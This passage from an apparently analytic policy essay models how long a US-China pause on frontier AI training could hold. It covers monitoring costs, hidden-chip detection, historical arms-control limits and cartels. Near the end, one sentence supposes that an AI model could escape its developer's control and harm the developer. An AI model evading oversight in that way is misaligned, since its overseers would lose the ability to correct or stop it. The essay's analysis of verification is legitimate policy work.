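|---|---|---|---|
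| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 24, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but both governments would rather race and score 1.0 than pay for the inspections.

### What a 32 percent chance of detection buys

When monitoring is just strong enough to deter cheating, mw equals ξ, and the chance of catching a breakout in time is 1 − e^(−0.383), or 32 percent. A government that cheats then has a 68 percent chance of scoring 3.2 and a 32 percent chance of scoring 1.0. Its average score is 2.5, the same as if it complied, so a government that decides by average score gains nothing by cheating.

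Like the one-in-three chance in the earlier payoff model, this deters only a government that calculates correctly, and a government that cheats anyway will succeed 68 percent of the time.

Better protection is expensive in this model. Keeping a breakout's chance of success down to β over a window of w months takes at least ln(1/β)/w findings a month. For a 10 percent chance and a 12-month window, that is 0.19 findings a month, six times what deterrence needs. Monitoring at that rate would cost each country 5.2, more than three times the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. Even on the first day, if both countries spent their entire gain on monitoring, a breakout would succeed 51 percent of the time.

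Inspection may be cheaper than that. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers a secret training run of about two years in the United States, with its chips hidden at 130 of some 235,000 possible sites. Fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 130 during the run. By the same arithmetic, a 32 percent chance takes about 700 inspections in total. Inspectors have to complete them within the response window, so they would need 700 a year if the window is 12 months and about 1,200 a year if it shrinks to 6.89 months.

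### What moves the end date

| Change to the main example | Shortest workable window, months | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 8.89, including the two months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
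| The leader expects 55 percent of control in a race | 8.94 | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | 6.89 | Cannot start |

Halving the cost of monitoring almost solves the problem. Gan's pause is due to last 36 months, and anyone who started cheating in month 31.8 or later could not catch up with the leader before it restarted on schedule.

Matched safety research makes the pause itself more valuable. Both countries promise to do as much safety research as the leader does and to let the other check. In Gan's simulation, this cuts the risk that remains after a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying the same cut to the assumed 10 percent risk raises C from 2.5 to 2.6, so cheating becomes slightly less tempting and each country will give up slightly more to prevent it. Gan counts the benefit only while both countries comply, so a country that cheats loses it.

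A follower with equal computing power is much harder to deter. Gan assumes that it does all its own research, which does not slow as the gap closes, so it makes up its six-month lag in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, a pause could begin, but by Gan's formulas it would stop being workable after about five months.

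China now has far less computing power than the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American companies own more than 70 percent of the world's AI computing power. Plan A would narrow the gap. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, an essay by Tom Davidson, gives the plan's 2040 shares as 35 percent for the United States and 20 percent for China. In Gan's model, a follower with half the leader's computing power and no help from copying catches up in 6.0 months, which is already too fast. China may be more willing to sign an agreement that makes the two sides more equal, but such an agreement may also be harder for either side to police.

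### How far to trust the inputs

Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and calls the payoffs illustrative, so the exact end date deserves little weight. The direction of the effect is more reliable, since the window shrinks in every variation Gan tries where chips keep accumulating.

Whether the agreement holds also depends on how dangerous a race would be. In Gan's model, governments that race face a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, but the simulation behind the model gives 80 percent. At 80 percent, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused than join the race, so its threat to restart isn't believable and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. The pause is workable only from then until month 10.4. If the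 risk from racing is 28 percent instead, the threat is believable from the start, but the pause is worth so little that the two countries give it up almost at once.

Davidson finds a similar weakness in Plan A's threat to destroy a cheater's data centres. If the United States cheated, China would have to choose between racing and a round of destruction in which both countries would lose their data centres. He worries that a government would hesitate for several days and that its response might then come too late.

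The cost of monitoring is as uncertain as the payoffs. At η = 27, deterring a breakout on the first day costs each country 0.86, more than the 0.8 it would spend on developing AI. Rodriguez and Cox give a far lower estimate for Plan A: verification equipment would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new data centre. If that were the full cost, the need for consent would hardly limit the length of the pause, which would depend mainly on how fast governments could react. But equipment in declared data centres cannot detect undeclared ones, and Gan leaves out any harm to security from letting inspectors in.

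Gan probably overestimates the strength of a follower that cheats. In the model, the follower uses its whole research programme, although much of it would sit in data centres that inspectors visit. A secret project could use only chips that nobody had traced. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that 98.5 percent of existing chips could be tracked down, while *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that about a million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced, or 5 percent, would remain unaccounted for.

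If the follower could hide a tenth of its computing power, its own research would run, under Gan's rule, at the square root of a tenth, or 32 percent, of the assumed speed. It would then need about 18 months to catch up at the start of the pause and about 11 months after two years, so the window would stay long enough for the full 36 months. This calculation favours the follower in one respect, because it assumes a small secret project could copy the leader's discoveries as fast as a national programme could.

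Gan also treats a breakout as decisive once the follower passes the frozen leader. In the simulation, however, a follower that cheats from the first day still loses the race to the top of the scale, even if nobody responds to the cheating. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's speed at the same capability. The leader restarts after 36 months and reaches the top first, in month 39.6. The breakout benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower can use it against the leader before the leader catches up.

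Some of Gan's other simplifications make a pause look easier. Gan assumes that if the leader cheated, the follower would have 12 months to respond. If that window also shrinks as chips accumulate, the pause ends at month 12.4 instead of month 18.9. Gan also assumes only two players, each acting as a single decision-maker. If several countries or companies could break out, the monitoring would have to suit whichever had the shortest window. Davidson adds that extra players make punishment harder. If Europe reached the frontier and kept some of its data centres within China's reach, the United States would depend on China to destroy them.

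### If chip stocks stopped growing

How fast chips accumulate affects the end date as much as anything else in the model. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, which matches Gan's six-month doubling. The world's stock grew more slowly, tripling in 2025, which is a doubling about every seven and a half months. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that new capacity was doubling every nine months. Gan calculated the end date for doubling times of three and six months. The other figures below come from the same equations, with the same starting lag and catch-up time, applied to a pause long enough to reach the end date.

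| Computing power doubles every | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 10.9 |
| 6 months | 18.9 |
| 9 months | About 27 |
| 18 months | About 51 |

The 18-month figure matters for Plan A, which would pause frontier development for five years, from 2035 to 2040. According to Davidson, computing power would grow by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year during that period under the plan. At the middle of that range, it would double every 18 months. Under Gan's other assumptions, the pause would then be workable for a little over four of its five years.

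If both countries froze their chip stocks on the first day, the follower in the main example would need 15.1 months to catch up, because it could not add chips while catching up. That would be true whether it cheated after one year or ten. The window would always exceed 6.89 months, so the formulas give no end date for the pause. Monitoring would still take 0.86 from each country's score, leaving 1.64, well above the 1.0 from racing.

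Freezing computing power would not make every agreement last. A follower six months behind with equal computing power would still catch up in 5.1 months, which is too soon for a pause to hold at Gan's monitoring cost. If monitoring cost half as much, a pause would hold as long as catching up took at least 3.45 months. A freeze would then let the leader and this follower pause indefinitely, whereas if computing power kept growing, their pause would fail after about five months.

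Another reason Davidson gives for considering a freeze is that the idle chips, which he calls "dry tinder", would speed up a race if the agreement collapsed. Under Plan A, total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase makes an explosion of AI-driven research about five times faster. A process that would take a year today could then take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Gan's square-root rule gives a smaller speed-up, about 3.2 times for each tenfold increase. The AI Futures Project accepts the danger, which is why Plan A includes the threat to destroy data centres.

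Gan's model, in which safety research does not improve as total computing power grows, omits a drawback of freezing chips. Davidson thinks extra chips could make AI safer, because developers could make AI more capable by using large models that reason in readable text, instead of smaller models whose reasoning people cannot follow. If chips were frozen, any later progress would have to come from better methods, which leak to secret projects more easily than hardware does.

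He is unsure which approach is safer overall but would start with the freeze, since governments could lift it later if they needed more chips. Growth would be much harder to reverse, because governments would have to destroy data centres and factories that had become enormously valuable.

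## Which conditions kept limits in place, and whether AI developers meet them

In Gan's model, how long a pause lasts depends on chips, monitoring and payoffs. The earlier cases suggest that other factors matter too, such as whether a party had another way to get what it gave up. The table compares twelve limits, the last five of which failed. It includes failures because any feature that the surviving limits happened to share would otherwise seem to explain their survival.

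A substitute is another way to get much of the benefit of what the limit forbids. The gain is low if breaking the limit would not bring a large or lasting advantage. A penalty means somebody could punish a breach without abandoning the limit, and an agreed review means the parties had settled in advance how to revisit the limit. The ratings are judgements based on the histories above.

| Limit | Clear line | Timely detection | Substitute | Low gain | Few parties or a chokepoint | Penalty | Agreed review | Outcome |
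|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test halt since 1996 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Holding |
| US and Russian ceilings, 1972–2026 | Yes | Yes, until 2020 | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Held for about 45 years, then expired |
| ABM Treaty, 1972–2002 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Held for 30 years, then the United States left |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Holding, though one member built a bomb |
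| Chemical Weapons Convention | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Mostly holding, though Syria cheated |
| Recombinant DNA rules | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Held, then relaxed as evidence arrived |
| 14-day embryo limit | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, until 2016 | Yes | Yes | No | Holding, but barely tested before 2016 |
| Nuclear test pause, 1958–61 | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | No | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
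| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922–36 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes | Japan left |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes | The Soviet Union secretly broke it for 20 years |
| Pauses on dangerous virus research | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Lifted and replaced several times |
| AI companies' safety promises, 2023–26 | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause |

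The limits that lasted differed most from those that failed in whether the parties had a good substitute for the technology and whether they had little to gain from it. Four of the seven lasting limits left the parties a good substitute, and none of the failed limits did. The pattern for low gain is similar, except that the Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted even though a nuclear bomb is very valuable to a threatened government. Alliances, export controls and inspectors had to offset that incentive.

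A limit seems to need a clear line between what is allowed and what is forbidden, but a clear line is not enough to make it last. No limit with a thoroughly vague line lasted, but the 1958 test pause and the naval treaty also ended, even though everybody understood what they forbade. The ease of detecting violations may have affected how limits ended more than whether they ended. Japan left the naval treaty openly, with two years' notice, because it could not hide a battleship, while the Soviet Union stayed in the germ weapons convention and cheated because it could hide the weapons.

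Having few parties was common among both the limits that held and those that failed, and two of the failures had agreed reviews. Penalties mattered less than one might expect. No body could punish a breach of the missile ceilings, though either side could respond to one by building more missiles. The response to Syria's gas attacks, which broke the chemical weapons treaty, was mild: the other members suspended some of its rights, as Wasil and colleagues recount.

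Twelve cases are too few to show with much confidence which conditions kept limits in place. Seven yes-or-no conditions can combine in 128 ways, far more than the number of cases. The cases are also not independent, because the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia were both parties to seven of the twelve limits. The conditions also tend to change together. For example, between refusing a missile freeze in 1964 and signing SALT I in 1972, the Soviet Union caught up in launchers, and satellites became good enough to count them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes the agreement to the satellites, but the two episodes alone cannot show which change mattered more.

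An agreement can also last a long time without the parties complying with it. NIPP (2026), an American think tank critical of arms control, argues that the United States is reluctant to act on violations and keeps honouring agreements that its opponents have broken. That fits SALT II, which the United States observed although the Soviet Union never made the required cut.

### When inspection reveals too much

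The table leaves out the far more common limits that rivals considered but never adopted. Their failure to adopt them is puzzling, because armed forces took about 2.2 percent of the world's output in 2016 and rivals could often keep the same balance of power for less. The usual explanation is that each side fears secret cheating, but Coe and Vaynman reply that a government can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in. If detection were certain and immediate, they argue, even the prospect of a decisive breakout need not prevent a deal, since a cheat would get only what it could have had by racing openly. Governments hold back because inspectors also learn things that would help the inspectors' side in a war or an arms race.

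An agreement therefore has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must first be good enough to deter cheating. Let λ be the chance that a secret attempt succeeds in one period, and τ the chance that monitoring exposes an attempt that has not yet succeeded. B is the most that the other side can offer for compliance, G is the advantage that success would bring, and c is the cost of trying. Leaving out discounting, cheating does not pay if

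[λ + τ(1 − λ)]B ≥ λG − c.

The left side is the reward the cheat could lose, multiplied by the chance that the other side finds out. If B is 10, G is 30 and c is 1, monitoring must expose at least 38 percent of unfinished attempts when an attempt has a 20 percent chance of success, and 71 percent when the chance is 30 percent.

The other requirement is an upper limit: monitoring must not reveal so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. If that happened once τ passed 60 percent, the rivals could make a deal in the first example but not in the second. A faster breakout can therefore rule out an agreement even when both sides want one.

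Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and at the office that ran Saddam Hussein's personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the dispute contributed to the 2003 invasion.

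The negotiators of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles got round the problem by greatly narrowing inspectors' access. The United States had first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. Under the final treaty, a sensor at one Soviet plant could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals were resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues, according to the New Books Network's page on the book, that a change of leader can make arms control possible. The 1987 treaty fits that argument, since Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power only in 1985.

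How serious this problem is for AI depends on what the limit covers. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, whereas looking at a missile does not give an inspector the missile. A leaked training method is as hard to take back as copied weights. American and Chinese developers are unlikely to show their training code to the other country's inspectors. Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence from publication, even though METR is an American evaluator that Anthropic had invited in.

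Developers would have to reveal much less under a cap on training compute, because inspectors could check it without seeing weights or code. But methods improve every year, allowing developers to train more capable models within the same cap. Preventing that would require supervising their research, where the most valuable secrets are.

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compare 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, and by how widely armies and industry use each technology. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology has few uses, so states could accept intrusive inspections without exposing much else. The uses of drones and cyber weapons are also hard to tell apart, but these technologies are in use almost everywhere, and states have failed to agree on limits for nearly every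 technology of that kind. AI seems to belong in this group, because the same chips can train a permitted model or a forbidden one, and companies and armies use AI for many purposes.

Coe and Vaynman name three things that could help: a neutral inspector who reports only whether a party complies, better surveillance from outside, and more open societies. None fully solves the problem for AI. A neutral inspectorate with access to every frontier developer would be an obvious target for spies. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what it is training. Outsiders can learn more about American companies than about Chinese ones, so the two governments would probably want different amounts of inspection, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Cold War.

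Coe and Vaynman's model treats the money spent on inspectors as trivial, while Gan's leaves out the secrets that inspectors might carry away. Counting both would leave less room for an agreement than either model suggests.

### How long agreements between companies last

Most frontier developers are companies, and the largest body of evidence on how companies keep mutual limits comes from cartels, in which rival firms agree to restrict output or keep prices high. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed dozens of studies and found that cartels lasted about five years on average, though many collapsed within a year and some lasted for decades.

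*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) covers 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels had seven members on average and lasted an average of 8.1 years, with a median of 7. These durations probably overstate how long cartels last, because prosecutors seldom learn of those that fail within months.

Nearly 80 percent of the 81 cartels ended with antitrust action, which is not surprising in a sample of convicted cartels. Some were already weak when the authorities acted. For example, the chemical company Rhône-Poulenc reported a cartel in the feed additive methionine that no longer had much effect on prices, but did not report its cartel in another chemical, in which the two members still controlled the whole world market.

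Cheating ended surprisingly few cartels. It was the main cause of collapse in only six of the 81, and in fewer than one in ten of the cartel episodes in the case studies that Levenstein and Suslow reviewed. Quarrels over how to adjust the agreement ended about a quarter of those episodes, and newcomers ended more than a third. Chinese producers raised their share of the vitamin B6 market from 3 percent in 1991 to 48 percent in 1993, and the cartel ended the next year.

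The evidence also complicates the theory that rivals keep to a limit because they fear a race. Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels were more likely to collapse if they retaliated against suspected cheats and less likely to if they had agreed on compensation. In the citric acid cartel, for example, a company that sold more than its quota had to buy from one that had sold less. Retaliation may be a result of a cartel's troubles as much as a cause, but the successful cartels mostly concentrated on getting good information and making small corrections. Corrections would be harder for AI developers, because a company that has trained a forbidden model cannot easily give up the advantage it gained.

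A pause differs from a cartel in two ways. Cartel members earn more by keeping their agreement, so each has a continuing reason to stay, whereas a paused AI company gives up possible profits in exchange for a lower risk of catastrophe, and most of that benefit goes to other people. Most cartels in the later study were also illegal and had to stay secret, while a government could enforce a pause. State support seems to help, since a sample of legal Japanese export cartels, which had their government's backing, lasted ten years on average.

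### How many developers a limit would have to bind

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The large American companies xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build models. Dozens of companies in China produce competitive models. Even the food-delivery company Meituan has one, LongCat 2.0, which it trained entirely on Chinese chips.

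Three developers could watch one another fairly easily, but thirty could not. If the Chinese government ordered its companies to comply, however, only two governments would have to trust each other.

The followers are also close behind the leaders. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models whose weights anyone can download with the best public models whose weights companies keep private. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

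Other estimates of how far Chinese AI models trail US ones vary. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a four-month gap, citing Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warns that export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a rival's output) could widen the gap to nine months. In July, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) had described the gap as shrinking.

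Comparisons of public models leave out any models the leading developers have not released. Anthropic paused the general release of its newest models in November, so the public gap could narrow even if the company's lead did not shrink when unreleased models are counted.

When AI developers have similar capabilities, one that breaks the limit is less likely to keep its lead for long, so it gains less from cheating. But a close follower can also overtake a paused leader sooner, which leaves less time to respond.

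A pause that did not bind the makers of open models would cost the leading developers more every month. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue in August at an annual rate of more than $65 billion, or about $1.25 billion a week. That income would not stop during a halt in training, because Anthropic could keep selling its existing models. But open models can already do many of the same coding tasks at a fraction of the cost, and after a three-month pause a leading developer could be competing with a free model of about the same ability. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, suggests that the American strategy of building frontier models may already be losing ground to cheaper ones.

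### The seven conditions in late 2026

| Condition | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clear line | Partly met | Inspectors could count training compute, but companies have struggled to define dangerous capabilities |
| Timely detection | Unmet | Satellites can find large data centres, but no inspectors check across borders what those centres train |
| Substitute | Partly met | Companies could keep selling existing models, but those models also speed up work on the next ones |
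| Low gain from crossing | Unmet | Developers expect large and perhaps lasting advantages from better models |
| Few parties or a chokepoint | Partly met | Three companies lead and a few firms make the best chips, but China has dozens of developers and its own chip industry |
| Penalty | Unmet | No law or treaty punishes a developer for crossing a shared limit |
| Agreed review | Unmet | The companies disagree on whether time or a safety milestone should end a pause |

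Among the older cases, the 1958 pause in nuclear testing looks most similar to the AI case. There too, the gain from breaking the limit was not low, and there was no penalty or agreed review. The pause lasted less than three years, even though what it prohibited was much clearer.

Some of these verdicts could change quickly, because governments could create penalties and a review procedure by passing a law or signing a treaty. Detection would take longer because it requires new equipment and permission to enter data centres.

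The gain from crossing the limit is the hardest condition to change, since it depends on what the next models can do. It also depends on what developers believe. A government would see little advantage in building a more powerful model first if it expected to lose control of it, but might see a decisive advantage if it expected to stay in control. Further accidents or better safety research might bring governments' views closer together.

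### Do the comparisons mislead?

There is a strong case against applying these histories to AI. Governments limited nuclear tests, missiles and germ weapons, which had narrow military purposes, and biologists limited a few kinds of experiment. AI has uses throughout the economy and, unlike nuclear explosions, can bring in $65 billion a year. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, lists further objections: software is hard to detect, private companies lead the field, experts disagree about the danger, and progress is fast and unpredictable.

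Unlike a warhead, stolen model weights can be copied to any number of computers. AI has also not caused a disaster comparable to the bombing of Hiroshima, which left little doubt about what a nuclear weapon could do. If these differences are large enough, a table of past limits would lead readers to think they know more than they do about whether a limit on AI would last.

Some of the differences make a limit on AI easier to keep. A large training run needs tens of thousands of chips from a handful of factories, while germ weapons never required anything made in so few places. A model that escaped its developer's control could also harm the developer first, so breaking the limit may be less attractive than it looks.

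Hatz replies to the critics that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ greatly, because it can show what to avoid. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, think the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. China could object in the same way to an AI limit that preserved the American lead, even if chips have little in common with uranium.

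Hatz also describes Baker's study of how inspectors verified nuclear agreements. Baker thinks verifying AI agreements could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear ones was, provided that governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods early. His claim is about what is technically possible, and the incentive to cheat would remain even if he is right.

The reply is more convincing about how to design a limit than about how long one would last. Past cases give negotiators good reasons to choose a line that inspectors can check, leave the parties a substitute, and agree on how the limit will end. But they are not a reliable basis for estimating the odds that an AI limit would last ten years, because none of them covered a technology that was already earning its developers tens of billions of dollars a year and helping to build its own successors.
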